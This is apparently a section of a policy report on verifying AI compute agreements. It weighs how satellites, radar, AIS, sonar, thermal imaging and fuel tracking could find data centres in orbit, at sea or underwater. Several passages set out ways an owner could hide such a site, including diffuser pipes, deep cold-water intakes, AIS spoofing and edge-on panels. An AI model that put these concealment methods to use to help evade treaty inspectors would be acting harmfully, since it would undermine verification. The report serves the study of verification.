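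A computing fleet in permanent sunlight might be easier to inspect, because its satellites would orbit in nearly the same plane. In the Starmind layout that Jangid and colleagues simulate, each sun-synchronous shell is a single ring of more than 11,000 satellites, spaced about 4 km apart. An inspector orbiting 10 km below the lowest ring would gain about 94 km on the ring's satellites with every orbit and pass beneath them all in about a month. From 10 km, a telescope with a lens 10 cm wide could show details about 7 cm across.

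Close inspection assumes the owner's cooperation. Huber points out that a satellite could easily move away from an inspector that tried to stay near it, and that normal collision-avoidance rules would rule out the closest passes. The proposal therefore requires the target to hold its orbit during an announced inspection. A camera passing at 10 km would need less cooperation than a neutron detector at 1 or 2 km, but an owner with something to hide could still turn the satellite's panels edge-on for the few minutes of each pass.

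## Finding an installation at sea

The ocean covers about 361 million square kilometres, and a 100-megawatt cluster could fit into one hull. If each cabinet of chips draws 140 kilowatts, the cluster needs about 715 cabinets. Allowing 5 square metres for each cabinet and its share of the aisle, they would take up about 3,600 square metres. Pumps, transformers and switchgear need room too, but a two-deck barge 120 metres long and 35 metres wide would probably hold everything except a power station.

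Cloud hides roughly two-thirds of the ocean from satellite cameras at any moment, and ships move between images. Operators also aim their sensors mostly at land and coasts, the areas that interest their customers, so much of the open ocean goes unrecorded even on clear days.

Navies have worked on this problem for decades. The Space Review dates the American effort to August 1969, when US intelligence added ocean surveillance to the tasks of its secret satellites because Soviet warships had begun to sail farther from home. In a declassified memo, *Augmentation of POPPY Facilities for Ocean Surveillance* (1970), the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, ordered an expansion of the ground facilities for POPPY, a series of satellites that intercepted radar signals. The Soviet Union paired its reactor-powered radar satellites with others that picked up ships' transmissions. Both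 types monitored the Falklands War of 1982, according to Naval Gazing's *Military Spaceflight Part 4*.

Warships carry many antennas and transmit often, but a data centre does not need to. The performance of today's military systems is secret, so the public and commercial systems described here give a lower limit on what a major power could find.

### Radar, cameras, transponders and radio locators

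Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is the best tool for a wide search. A satellite carrying the radar sends microwave pulses down at an angle. Smooth water reflects most of them away, while the metal corners of a hull reflect them back to the satellite, so a ship appears as a bright spot on a dark sea. The radar works at night and through cloud.

Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites supply most of the free radar images. ESA lists three main modes, with coarser resolution for wider strips: 5 metres over a strip 80 km wide, 5 by 20 metres over 250 km, and 20 by 40 metres over 400 km. One satellite repeats its track every 12 days, and a pair repeats it every 6. ESA scheduled manoeuvres for June to restore the six-day interval with two new satellites (*Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates*, 2026).

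Those intervals apply only where the radar is running in a wide mode, which it can do for at most 25 minutes of each orbit of about 99 minutes according to *Deformation monitoring with Sentinel-1 Wave mode data* (2024), or 30 according to newer slides from ESA. Over open ocean the default is a "wave mode" designed for studying waves, which, according to ESA, records a 20 km square every 100 km along the track. That is 1.6 per cent of the area the 250 km mode would cover (400 square kilometres out of 25,000), so a barge moored in mid-ocean could easily go unrecorded for months.

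Cameras are better at showing what an object is. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph a given area about every five days at 10-metre resolution, so the 120-metre barge would be 12 pixels long. The sharpest commercial cameras resolve about 0.3 metres, which would make it 400 pixels long, but they photograph a strip only about 13 km wide.

Most large ships also carry a transponder for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position, speed and course to prevent collisions. A crew can switch it off or make it transmit a false position. AIS is still useful in a search because it identifies the ships that broadcast accurately, leaving fewer to investigate. The newest Sentinel-1 satellites carry AIS receivers alongside their radars, so they can collect radar images and AIS signals at the same time.

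Other satellites locate ships by their radio emissions, especially from navigation radars. HawkEye 360, an American company, flies 30 satellites in groups of three, according to Washington Technology's *HawkEye 360 files to go public* (2026). A signal reaches the three at slightly different times. Each microsecond of difference between two satellites means the source is 300 metres farther from one than from the other, so a computer can calculate the source's position. The company's largest federal customer is the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran POPPY.

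Unseenlabs, a French competitor, locates each emitter with a single satellite. In 2024, when the company had 15 satellites, ESA described a footprint of up to 300,000 square kilometres per pass, an accuracy of up to 1 km and a revisit time of about three hours. Sensors and Systems' *New Satellites Launching to Enhance Maritime Visibility* (2025) reports 17 satellites.

| Sensor | Finest detail | Coverage in one pass | Usual revisit | Main weakness |
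|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 radar, main mode | 5 × 20 m | 250 km strip | 6 days with two satellites | Little use over open ocean |
| Sentinel-1 radar, wave mode | 5 m | 20 km squares, 100 km apart | Irregular for any one place | Covers very little |
| Sentinel-2 camera | 10 m | 290 km strip | 5 days | Cloud, darkness, mostly coastal |
| Best commercial camera | 0.3 m | 13 km strip | Daily or better at a chosen place | Needs to know where to point |
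| AIS transponders | Position from GPS | Worldwide | Minutes to hours | Owner can switch off or falsify |
| Unseenlabs radio locators | About 1 km | 550 km square | About 3 hours | A silent object escapes |

A state without its own satellites can buy much of this data. *BATMAN*, a 2023 paper on maritime tracking, lists companies that sell images (Planet and Maxar), radar data (ICEYE and Capella) and AIS records (Spire and ORBCOMM). Small states are therefore better able to find installations at sea than in orbit, where few can monitor anything themselves.

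### From a wide search to a close look

No sensor in the table combines wide coverage with fine resolution, so analysts find a target with a wide-coverage sensor and then point a high-resolution one at it. This works only if the target is still near where the first sensor found it.

Suppose a commercial camera passes six hours after a radar detection. A ship travelling at 10 knots (18.5 km per hour) could be anywhere within 111 km of where the radar detected it, a circle of about 39,000 square kilometres. The camera photographs a strip 13 km wide, so it would need 17 strips to cover that circle. An object drifting at 1 knot would be within 11 km, so two strips would be enough. A moored barge would need one picture. An AIS track or a second radar pass can shrink the circle for the moving ship, so analysts want several sensors to pass close together in time.

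### The Global Fishing Watch survey

Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks activity at sea, ran the largest public test of these methods. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared Sentinel-1 images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS messages to find ships missing from public tracking data.

A program first looked for pixels much brighter than the surrounding sea. It flagged a pixel if

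x > μ + nσ

where x is the brightness of the pixel, μ is the average brightness of the sea around it and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much that brightness varies. The threshold n ranged from 14 to 24, depending on the satellite and the period. A neural network then rejected false alarms and estimated each object's length.

Next, the researchers estimated where each ship with AIS was when the radar image was taken, using its positions before and after. They scored every possible pairing of a ship and a radar detection by location, length and the chance that the radar would have detected a ship of that size. They calculated that ships with AIS should appear about 17 million times in the images, and accepted the highest-scoring pairings until they had that many matches. The total is therefore more reliable than any individual match, and an inspector should not accuse a particular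 ship on this evidence alone.

On average, about 63,300 vessels were present in the area at any moment. Public tracking data missed 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30 per cent of the others, mainly transport and energy vessels. Many of the untracked transport and energy vessels may have been broadcasting normally, because most were in parts of Asia where satellites receive AIS signals poorly.

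The radar detected more than 95 per cent of vessels longer than 50 metres, about 80 per cent of those between 25 and 50 metres, and far fewer of those under 25 metres. Its length estimates were typically off by 22 metres. The program that separated fishing vessels from others relied mostly on the vessel's length and surroundings, and was right about 90 per cent of the time.

To find fixed structures, Paolo and colleagues combined six months of images by taking the median brightness at each point. This removes ships that appear in only a few images and keeps fixed structures such as oil platforms. They found about 28,000 structures at the end of 2021, of which 48 per cent were wind turbines and 38 per cent oil structures in the main producing areas. A second neural network sorted structures into wind, oil, other and noise with 98.9 per cent accuracy. It had no category for data centres, so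 a floating one might be classified as "other" or mistaken for an oil platform.

The survey covered just over 15 per cent of the ocean, or about 54 million square kilometres. More than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place there, so the coverage is good for studying fishing. It is much less useful for arms control, because someone trying to avoid detection could build in the rest of the ocean.

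### Newer surveys and the high seas

Global Fishing Watch has since added Sentinel-2 images. Its announcement *In landmark year for ocean transparency*, on its work in 2025, reports that this tripled its detection capacity and that its satellite coverage is 291 million square kilometres. That would be four-fifths of the ocean, but the announcement does not explain how Global Fishing Watch calculated the area. The dataset *Vessel detections from Sentinel 2* (2026) covers most exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from the coast, and marine protected areas. It still excludes much of the high seas.

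Global Fishing Watch's *A Research Roadmap* (2026) describes a further survey, in which Planet's cameras photograph coastal waters every one to three weeks. The survey processes about 2 million square kilometres of imagery a day. At that rate, one pass over the whole ocean would take six months, even without cloud. The organisation is also training models to recognise individual ships by their appearance, which could help track a known computing ship after it switched off its transponder.

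Radar search has had at least one real test far from shore. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (2022) used radar and AIS to survey almost 1.2 million square kilometres of the Indian and Pacific Oceans, much of it high seas. It found no sign of a large untracked fleet in the waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati. So radar can search the open ocean when someone pays for the images, although the test covered only a third of one per cent of the ocean.

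Two studies of protected waters suggest how many other vessels a search would find. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (2025) reports industrial fishing in 47 per cent of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024, with two-thirds of the vessel detections untracked. Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025), in *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres when a satellite passed over areas that ban industrial fishing. The results are compatible because the first counts areas where fishing occurred at any time in three years, while the second counts vessels at one moment. In waters as empty as the second study's, a large ship that stayed for weeks would be conspicuous.

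### A moored barge

A barge that stays in one place is the easiest to find because each new image adds evidence. *Offshore oil and gas platform dynamics in the North Sea* (Spanier, Hoeser and colleagues, 2026) used quarterly median images to track oil and gas platforms in the North Sea, the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. It counted 3,728 platforms in early 2025. Since 2017, operators had installed or moved 2,763 platforms to new sites and removed or relocated 2,718, so new structures routinely appear offshore.

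An object must appear in more than half of a quarter's images to remain in the median, so a new barge might take a couple of months to show up. Coverage also has gaps in busy seas. Sentinel-1 does not consistently image an area about 400 km across in the central Gulf of Mexico.

Coarse radar can make a barge look much larger than it is. Some echoes bounce between a platform's walls and the water and arrive late, which smears them over a larger area. *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (Spanier, Hoeser and Kuenzer, 2025) describes a platform measuring 120 by 70 metres that appears as a patch of 290 by 230 metres, nearly eight times its true area. Analysts would need a high-resolution camera to measure the hull, but they could wait for a clear day because the barge is moored.

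Some floating data centres are designed to stay in port. MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026) describes a Japanese plan to moor them at existing quays, where power and communications are easier to arrange. Paolo and colleagues excluded everything within 1 km of the shore because rocks and uncertain coastlines cause false alarms, so their method would miss a data centre moored there. However, commercial satellites often photograph major ports, so the difficulty would be recognising the data centre among the other vessels.

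### A ship under way

A computing ship could be any of thousands of vessels. Based on figures from Paolo and colleagues, about 7,000 to 11,000 non-fishing vessels in their study area were missing from public tracking at any moment. If the radar satellite passed overhead, it would almost certainly detect a 120-metre ship, but its length estimates are typically off by 22 metres, so the ship would match many tankers and freighters. The operator could also keep the ship's transponder on and claim it was one of them.

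A computing ship's behaviour might be more revealing. A freighter earns money by carrying cargo between ports, whereas a computing ship needs to travel only for fuel, repairs and crew changes. An apparent freighter that circled in empty water for three months would attract attention. Survey ships, drillships and tankers used for storage also stay at sea for long periods, so loitering would justify little more than a closer look. The owner could also avoid suspicion by sailing the ship on ordinary routes with the computers running.

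### A fleet of drifting nodes

How easily radar can detect wave-powered vessels of the kind Panthalassa is building depends largely on how they float. The Jerusalem Post describes a 52-metre hull with a shape at the bottom that serves as an underwater sail. Sentinel-1 would usually detect the hull if it lay flat on the surface, but if it floated upright, only the top, perhaps 8 metres across, would be visible to radar. Paolo and colleagues missed most vessels under 15 metres, though a small steel object can still show up because metal reflects radar strongly.

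A 100 MW fleet of 500 such vessels spread over 100,000 square kilometres would have a density of 50 per 10,000 square kilometres. In quiet waters, Paolo and colleagues found at most 5.4 false alarms per 10,000 square kilometres, and some of those were probably real ships. If the radar detected 60 per cent of the vessels, it would record 30 per 10,000 square kilometres, nearly six times the highest estimate for false alarms. If it detected only 10 per cent, it would record 5, and a single image would look much like one of ordinary sea.

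Repeated images would help in the second case, because slow-moving nodes stay in the area while false alarms caused by waves do not recur in the same pattern. Analysts would also need to photograph only one node up close to learn what the others probably were. A fleet is therefore harder to count than a barge, but there are many more chances to discover it. Its operator also has a good reason to fit transponders, since an unlit, uncrewed steel object endangers other ships.

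### Under the surface

Radar waves penetrate only millimetres of seawater, and cameras can't see much deeper in muddy coastal water, so a module on the seabed would be invisible to nearly every satellite. Satellites could still detect structures above the water, like Lingang's, and the ships that install and service the module. If a maintenance ship keeps stopping at a spot where nothing is visible on the surface, that spot is worth searching with sonar.

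Side-scan sonar sends sound pulses sideways from a device towed behind a ship and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. It can show objects less than a metre across, but surveying with it is slow. A sonar that covers a strip 400 metres wide at 4 knots surveys about 71 square kilometres a day, so searching 10,000 square kilometres would take 140 days. Surveying only the waters less than 200 metres deep, about 7 per cent of the ocean, would take one ship almost 1,000 years.

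Between 2014 and 2017, ships searching for Malaysia Airlines flight 370 surveyed 120,000 square kilometres of the southern Indian Ocean with sonar. They did not find the aircraft, but they did find several shipwrecks, which are closer in size to a data module. Sonar is therefore suited to checking a suspected site rather than finding one. A foreign survey ship would also need China's permission to work around Lingang.

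Fixed hydrophones, or underwater microphones, can detect sound from much farther away. Low-pitched sound travels far in deep water because layers of different temperature and pressure bend it back towards a channel between them. The United States used this effect in SOSUS, a network of seabed hydrophones for tracking Soviet submarines. Grey Dynamics' *U.S. Ocean Surveillance Systems* reports that SOSUS had 20 shore stations by the mid-1970s, but that the ability to track Soviet nuclear submarines at long range had declined substantially by the end of the Cold War. Quieter submarines were a major reason for this decline.

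The network that monitors the ban on nuclear tests has 11 stations for underwater sound. In 2017 two of them, roughly 6,000 and 8,000 km away, recorded a sound linked to the loss of the Argentine submarine *San Juan*. That sound came from a single violent event, whereas a data centre makes a steady noise from its pumps and transformers. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, so the hum in China is at 100 hertz. A hydrophone nearby could probably pick that up, but shallow water carries low-frequency sound poorly, and the wind turbines and ships around a site like Lingang make similar sounds. There is no public information on how far away current military networks could detect such a source. A builder could also reduce the noise by putting the pumps on soft mounts, as submarine designers do.

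### Evidence from before deployment

A search could start in shipyards instead of at sea. If 500 yards can build a suitable hull and each covers 2 square kilometres, the area to search is 1,000 square kilometres, a tiny fraction of the ocean's area. A commercial imaging satellite could photograph every yard many times in the months it takes to build a barge.

Observers would learn less from the months a hull spends in the yard than they did from the months spent building a missile silo. A silo was in its final position from the first day of digging, but a hull's destination is unknown until it leaves the yard. The yard could also do the work in a covered hall, or convert an old ship and leave its outline nearly unchanged.

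The most distinctive part of the work may be brief. A set of 715 cabinets, at about 1.5 tonnes each, weighs roughly 1,100 tonnes and would arrive in 72 loads if each lorry carried ten. That is little traffic for a large yard, and the lorries could look like any others. Large seawater pumps and electrical equipment might be easier to notice while still on the quay. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* advertises standardised barges of 75 to 100 MW, built in series. Once analysts had identified the first, they could recognise later copies much earlier.

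An installation can also be detected while it is being towed to its site. A tow at 5 knots covers about 220 km a day, so a journey of 5,000 km takes more than three weeks. Tugs usually broadcast their positions, and a large barge is easy to detect by radar. A treaty could start counting a barge when it leaves the yard, just as SALT I tied its rules to a submarine's sea trials.

Radar can record installation work at the destination. *Global Offshore Wind Infrastructure* (Hoeser, Bachofer and Kuenzer, 2026) compiles radar histories of 15,606 offshore wind sites from 2016 to 2025. A program labels each radar pass over a site as showing open water, a foundation, a finished turbine, a visiting vessel or another stage of the work. It can also detect when a floating turbine leaves its mooring for repairs. The program scored 0.84 against expert labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

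The same approach could date the piles and frame of a centre like Lingang. Its precision depends on how often the radar passes over, which was up to daily in the European Union but typically every 12 days elsewhere. Cable laying could provide further evidence. Only a few dozen specialised ships can lay long submarine cables, so an analyst could follow one to a place where no wind farm, island or oil field seemed to need a cable.

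All this is most useful if someone saves the images. Analysts might not recognise the first hull as a data centre when it leaves the yard, but once they identify it at sea, they can search the archive to find which yard built it and whether that yard built others.

### Data centre, power barge or oil platform

At close range, the best clue is what goes in and out. An oil platform sends away oil or gas by pipe or tanker, and a power barge sends away electricity through a cable. A data centre consumes a great deal of electricity and exports only data, so its only large physical output is warm water.

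| Feature | Floating data centre | Power barge | Oil or gas platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main structures | Closed halls, pumps, transformers | Engines or turbines, transformers | Drilling tower, flare, process pipes |
| Exhaust stacks | Only if it generates its own power | Many, if it burns fuel | Some |
| Power cable | Brings electricity in, or absent | Takes electricity out | Often absent |
| Regular visitors | Crew and parts, perhaps fuel ships | Fuel ships | Supply ships, often tankers |

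Atomarine plans to place up to six computing barges side by side, 450 MW in all, next to a gas-burning power vessel. A camera could show a power station at sea with no cable to shore and a row of closed halls beside it, an arrangement few other businesses would need. The company expects to cool the halls with seawater instead of cooling towers, so the site would lack one of the more familiar features of data centres on land.

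A single hull with its own generators is more ambiguous, because from above it would look much like a power barge, which also has exhaust stacks and transformers. A photograph cannot show a submarine cable under the water or which way the current flows through it. If the nearest coast has an electricity grid that could use the power, an analyst might have to find out whether the grid receives any from the vessel.

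Some other industrial barges would be even harder to rule out. A plant making hydrogen at sea also uses large amounts of electricity, though it would need tanks or a pipe for its product. A barge mining Bitcoin would have the same closed halls, pumps and transformers as an AI cluster, and its only output would also be data. Its chips cannot train an AI model, but analysts could not see that difference with any camera or radar.

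## Heat and power supply at sea

A data centre on land usually keeps its chillers and fans outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Analysts can then estimate the site's power by counting the fans. Cooling with seawater makes most of this equipment unnecessary. In China's undersea centres, according to MERICS's *China is commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers*, pumps push seawater through radiators behind the server racks. Microsoft used a similar system in Project Natick, a module it placed on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, in 2018. ITPro's *Microsoft drops a clean energy data centre into the North Sea* traces the design to submarines and describes how the warmed water went back into the sea. A barge could have the same kind of pumps and radiators inside its hull, with only an intake and an outlet below the waterline.

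If a site has no chillers, though, its total electricity supply is a better guide to its IT power. Li Zhen, a professor at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that cooling takes about a third of the electricity in a conventional data centre and about a tenth in an undersea one. A 100 MW supply could therefore run at most about 67 MW of computers in a conventional centre and about 90 MW in an undersea one. The warm water is harder to measure than the electricity supply, but every design produces it.

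### How large the warm patch could be

*Computing at Sea* (2026), a review of floating and offshore designs, gives 3 to 5°C as the typical warming of the cooling water. Removing 100 MW of heat at that rise requires 5 to 8 cubic metres of seawater per second, compared with 2.4 at a rise of 10°C. The review estimates that a 100 MW centre puts 85 to 90 MW into its coolant, so the rest presumably leaves through the air or the hull.

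Warm water is lighter than cold water. If the outlet is near the surface, the discharge spreads out in a thin layer and loses heat to the air through evaporation, direct contact and infrared radiation. Engineers combine the three into a heat transfer coefficient, *K*, the number of watts that each square metre loses for every degree of warming. Once the patch stops growing, its area is

A = P / (K × ΔT)

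where P is the heat in watts and ΔT is the warming in degrees. With a *K* of 40, 100 MW would warm 2.5 square kilometres by 1°C, and 24 MW would warm 0.6. These areas are this report's own estimates, and they are upper bounds because they assume that all the heat reaches the surface and stays in one patch.

The coefficient, *K*, comes from studies of power stations. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) gives a range of 20 to 40 for cooling ponds. *Observation and Assessment of Heat Transfer Coefficient of Thermal Discharge* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses measurements taken from fishing boats beside a nuclear plant in the South China Sea over three days in July 2023. Three standard methods gave averages between 48.5 and 50.4, depending mainly on the wind. A fourth, from an official Chinese design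 standard, gave 176 because the standard contains a unit-conversion error. At a *K* of 50, the patch for 100 MW would shrink to 2 square kilometres, and at 20 it would grow to 5.

The table applies a *K* of 40 to real and planned facilities. The power figure for Natick, about 240 kilowatts for 864 servers, comes from AIwire (2018). The largest facility is an undersea centre that HiCloud has agreed to work on, according to *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* (Knapp, 2026). The last column uses the 100-metre pixels of the thermal sensors on Landsat 8 and 9, two American satellites whose images are free.

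| Facility | Heat | Largest area warmed by 1°C | Landsat pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panthalassa Ocean 4 (planned) | 0.2 MW | 0.005 km² | 0.5 |
| Microsoft Natick | 0.24 MW | 0.006 km² | 0.6 |
| Lingang, first phase | 2.3 MW | 0.06 km² | 6 |
| Lingang, as planned | 24 MW | 0.6 km² | 60 |
| Reference cluster | 100 MW | 2.5 km² | 250 |
| HiCloud's next project (planned) | 500 MW | 12.5 km² | 1,250 |

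### How the sea weakens the signal

Real patches will be smaller because water cools slowly. *How Much Is Too Little to Detect Impacts?* describes a warm layer about 2 metres thick at a coastal nuclear plant in Brazil. A layer that thick would take 57 hours to lose about two-thirds of its extra heat to the air. In that time, even a gentle current of 0.1 metres per second would carry it 20 km, and it would mix with cooler water along the way. Most of the heat would eventually leave the sea, but from an area so large that the warming would be a tiny fraction of a degree.

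*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) instead estimates warming from how the heat mixes with the water. For a 150 MW cluster 300 metres wide in a current of 5 millimetres per second, heat mixed through the full depth of 35 metres would warm the water by about 0.68°C. In summer, when a warm upper layer floats on colder water and resists mixing, the heat might stay in the top 10 metres and warm them by about 2.4°C. In an ordinary tidal current of 0.25 metres per second, the warming would be about 0.01°C and 0.05°C respectively.

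A ship under way would leave even less trace. At 10 knots, a hull 35 metres wide and 10 metres deep sweeps through about 1,800 cubic metres of water per second, and 100 MW would warm that by 0.014°C.

Depth can also help the owner conceal the heat. Warm water released near the seabed mixes with its surroundings as it rises, and in summer it may stop rising before it reaches the warm upper layer. But depth does not guarantee concealment. In 2000 the Multispectral Thermal Imager, an American research satellite, photographed the Texas reservoir that cools the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. The plant takes in and releases its cooling water about 10 metres down, the same depth as Lingang. According to the Multispectral Thermal Imager Project's *Thermal Discharge at Power Plants*, the images helped to confirm that the reservoir was cooling the water efficiently. However, the plant releases gigawatts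 of heat into a lake, where the warm water cannot drift away.

An owner could hide the heat cheaply. Zhang and von Hippel suggest laying a long, perforated pipe in deep water, so that the discharge mixes before it reaches the surface. They calculate that a reactor producing 1 GW of heat would need 1,200 cubic metres of water per second to limit the warming to 0.2°C, which only a large river could supply. A 100 MW heat source would need about 120 cubic metres per second. In the sea, a current of 0.2 metres per second would supply that much through a section 10 metres deep and 60 metres wide, so a pipe 60 metres long might be enough.

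A barge could also draw its cooling water from below the warm upper layer. If that water was 10°C colder than the surface and the computers warmed it by 10°C, it would come out at surface temperature, and a thermal camera could not distinguish it from the surrounding water.

### What thermal satellites have recorded

Infrared light from the sea comes from roughly the top hundredth of a millimetre, so a thermal image cannot directly show a warm layer that stays below the surface. Cloud blocks the view entirely. The surface skin is usually a few tenths of a degree cooler than the water just below it. On a calm, sunny day, the top metre can be a degree or two warmer than the water beneath.

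Landsat 8 and 9 together pass over the same place every eight days. ASTER, an American and Japanese instrument launched in 1999, has 90-metre pixels and can detect a temperature difference of 0.2°C, according to Zhang and von Hippel. Weather satellites record sea temperature every day, but in pixels at least several hundred metres wide. The sharpest civilian thermal images come from SatVu, a British company whose sensor has a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu's *Unlocking Hidden Insights* says the sensor works between 3.7 and 5 micrometres, where reflected sunlight can interfere by day.

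Satellite sensors should easily be sensitive enough to detect a 100 MW heat source. A sensor should register a source smaller than a pixel if the source's area multiplied by its extra temperature exceeds the pixel's area multiplied by the smallest temperature difference the sensor can measure. For ASTER this threshold is about 1,600 m²·°C, and 100 MW could produce at most 2.5 million m²·°C. Natural patches of warm and cool water are a much bigger obstacle than sensor noise. At a nuclear plant in Taiwan, *Can resistant coral-Symbiodinium associations enable coral communities to survive climate change?* found warming of 2 to 3°C that stayed in the top 3 metres. Cold water rising from below changed the temperature at the same place by 8 to 10°C within a day.

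Satellites can measure the temperature of coastal plumes accurately in good conditions. *Application of Landsat Thematic Mapper data for coastal thermal plume analysis* compared a 1986 image of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California with measurements taken in the water at the same time. The two agreed to within about 0.6°C.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Thermal Discharges from Nuclear Power Plants*, studied the Haiyang plant on the Yellow Sea, which releases its cooling water at the surface. Its two reactors have a combined electrical capacity of about 2,500 MW, so they put roughly 4 to 5 GW of heat into the sea, more than forty times as much as the reference cluster. Before the reactors started, water temperatures at the future outlet and intake differed by at most about 0.5°C. Afterwards, the outlet was 4.6°C warmer than the intake in September and 7.3°C warmer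 in January.

For each season, Wang and colleagues also outlined all the water that was ever at least 1°C warmer than a reference area. The outline enclosed 33.4 square kilometres in summer and 19.3 in winter, when stronger vertical mixing breaks up the plume. The tide pushed the warm water into a bay and then out past a headland, so a single image showed only part of the outlined area. The study had 139 good images from more than eleven years, about one a month, so an inspector with Landsat alone would wait much longer than eight days for one.

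### Two reactors of about the right size

Most published plumes come from power stations far larger than any planned data centre at sea. North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex is a better comparison because it has two small reactors, which discharge into the Kuryong River. The newer one, an experimental light-water reactor, has a nominal thermal power of 100 MW, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025).

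Ha, Jeong and Koh (2024), in *Assessing Yongbyon Reactor Operations Using Landsat Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery*, used five Landsat images of the Yongbyon reactor, averaging three pixels near the water intake and three near the outlet. The outlet was 2.2 and 2.8°C warmer than the intake on the two days when a sharper camera showed water flowing out, and 0.45 to 1.4°C warmer on the other three. Their best method can be wrong by about 1.1°C at each point, and they added these errors to get 2.2°C for the difference, so the result is barely significant.

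That error estimate is probably too high, because haze affects two points a few hundred metres apart in nearly the same way. Pixel size is a bigger problem, since a 100-metre pixel can easily include some riverbank. Ha and colleagues also knew exactly where to look, and nobody outside North Korea knows how close to full power the reactor was running.

The older reactor produces only about 25 MW of heat, close to the planned capacity of Lingang. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* still found its discharge in Landsat images from January and February 2022. The discharge was up to 3°C warmer than the river, which was frozen except for a semicircle of open water around the outlet. A data centre in a sheltered, icy harbour might be just as obvious, but the open sea off Shanghai does not freeze.

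Sharper and more frequent images made the Yongbyon evidence much stronger. SatVu's *Use case* on the site shows few signs of heat on 28 October 2023, a hazy, ambiguous image on 17 November, and clearly warmer water on 23 November and 6 December. Lewis and Schmerler, in *North Korea’s Experimental Light-Water Reactor (ELWR) is Possibly Operating*, found a large outflow in 58 consecutive satellite images over 73 days, which makes a brief pump test an unlikely explanation. When the reactor appeared to shut down in August 2025, the visible outflow also stopped.

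Ordinary cameras can sometimes find a discharge at sea. Zhang and von Hippel reproduce an image from 2000 in which cooling water from two Indian research reactors, which together produced up to 140 MW of heat, appears as a lighter stream in the darker water of a bay. The colour probably came from sediment or foam, so a clean discharge below the surface might not show up.

### Measurements around undersea data centres

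The few published temperatures from undersea data centres come from the companies that built them. *20,000 Terabytes Under The Sea* quotes the Natick team, which expected in 2017 that water metres downstream would be "a few thousandths of a degree warmer at most". That is plausible, since 240 kW would warm a flow of 20 cubic metres per second by 0.003°C. But Natick is a poor guide to large clusters, because 100 MW would warm the same flow by more than 1°C.

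A HiCloud representative told Scientific American that a test pod in the Pearl River had warmed the surrounding water by less than one degree in 2020. The company gives the same figure for its modules off Hainan, according to Knapp. Neither statement is much use without the modules' power and how far away and how deep the temperature was measured. No measurements from Lingang appear to be public. Rick Stafford, a marine biologist at Bournemouth University, told the Guardian in the report reprinted by Ammon News that the local warming would not be far-reaching.

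### How much power makes a plume detectable

Suppose an analyst needs ten neighbouring Landsat pixels, an area of 0.1 square kilometres, to be at least 1°C warmer than the surrounding water. *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) used ten pixels as a rough minimum for recognising an operating factory from its heat. The 1°C threshold is twice the natural difference at Haiyang. 4 MW would be enough according to the upper-bound formula. Scaling down the Haiyang outlines in proportion to their heat gives about 13 MW in summer and 23 MW in winter.

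Both results are too low, because the Haiyang outlines combine many images and a small plume, which has more edge for its area, mixes away faster than a large one. Given several clear images, a Landsat analyst who knew the location could probably detect a surface discharge of about 100 MW in coastal water. In a frozen or nearly still harbour, 25 MW might be enough.

An unknown site would probably have to release several hundred megawatts of heat before an analyst could distinguish its plume from the many natural warm patches. HiCloud's proposed 500 MW centre might be detectable if it released its cooling water near the surface. No power level guarantees detection if the owner uses a diffuser pipe or deep, cold water. Lingang's first phase, at 2.3 MW and 10 metres down, is almost certainly undetectable by its heat.

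Measuring the heat is harder still. Jack Hills of Los Alamos National Laboratory, quoted by the Multispectral Thermal Imager Project, says an analyst can work out a plant's output from the flow and temperature of the discharge before it mixes. After mixing, the analyst needs the thickness of the warm layer, which depends on the wind and does not appear in the image. If the layer might be 1 metre or 3 metres thick, its estimated heat content is uncertain by a factor of three.

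### Gas and other fuels

A cluster far from shore needs its own power station, and for now that mostly means burning fuel. Gas turbines that are 40 per cent efficient would burn 250 MW of gas to produce 100 MW of electricity. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) releases about 50 gigajoules per tonne, so they would use about 430 tonnes a day. A large LNG carrier holds 174,000 cubic metres, or roughly 78,000 tonnes, enough for six months. Atomarine expects pumps and other equipment to add about a tenth to the power its barges draw, which would reduce the supply to about five and a half months.

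Fuel deliveries come closer than any other evidence about power supply to measuring how much electricity a site uses. An analyst who knew that a barge had received 157,000 tonnes of LNG in a year could estimate its average power, with generator efficiency as the main uncertainty. At 35 per cent efficiency the fuel would provide 87 MW, and at 60 per cent, which large plants reach by using exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine, 150 MW.

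A radar satellite could easily miss a fuel delivery. If it passes every six days and a carrier takes a day to unload, the chance of imaging any one visit is one in six. The carrier's AIS transponder would be more useful, since its messages include the ship's draught, which decreases as it unloads. Operators can also avoid deliveries altogether by mooring a barge beside an offshore gas field and taking fuel through a pipe.

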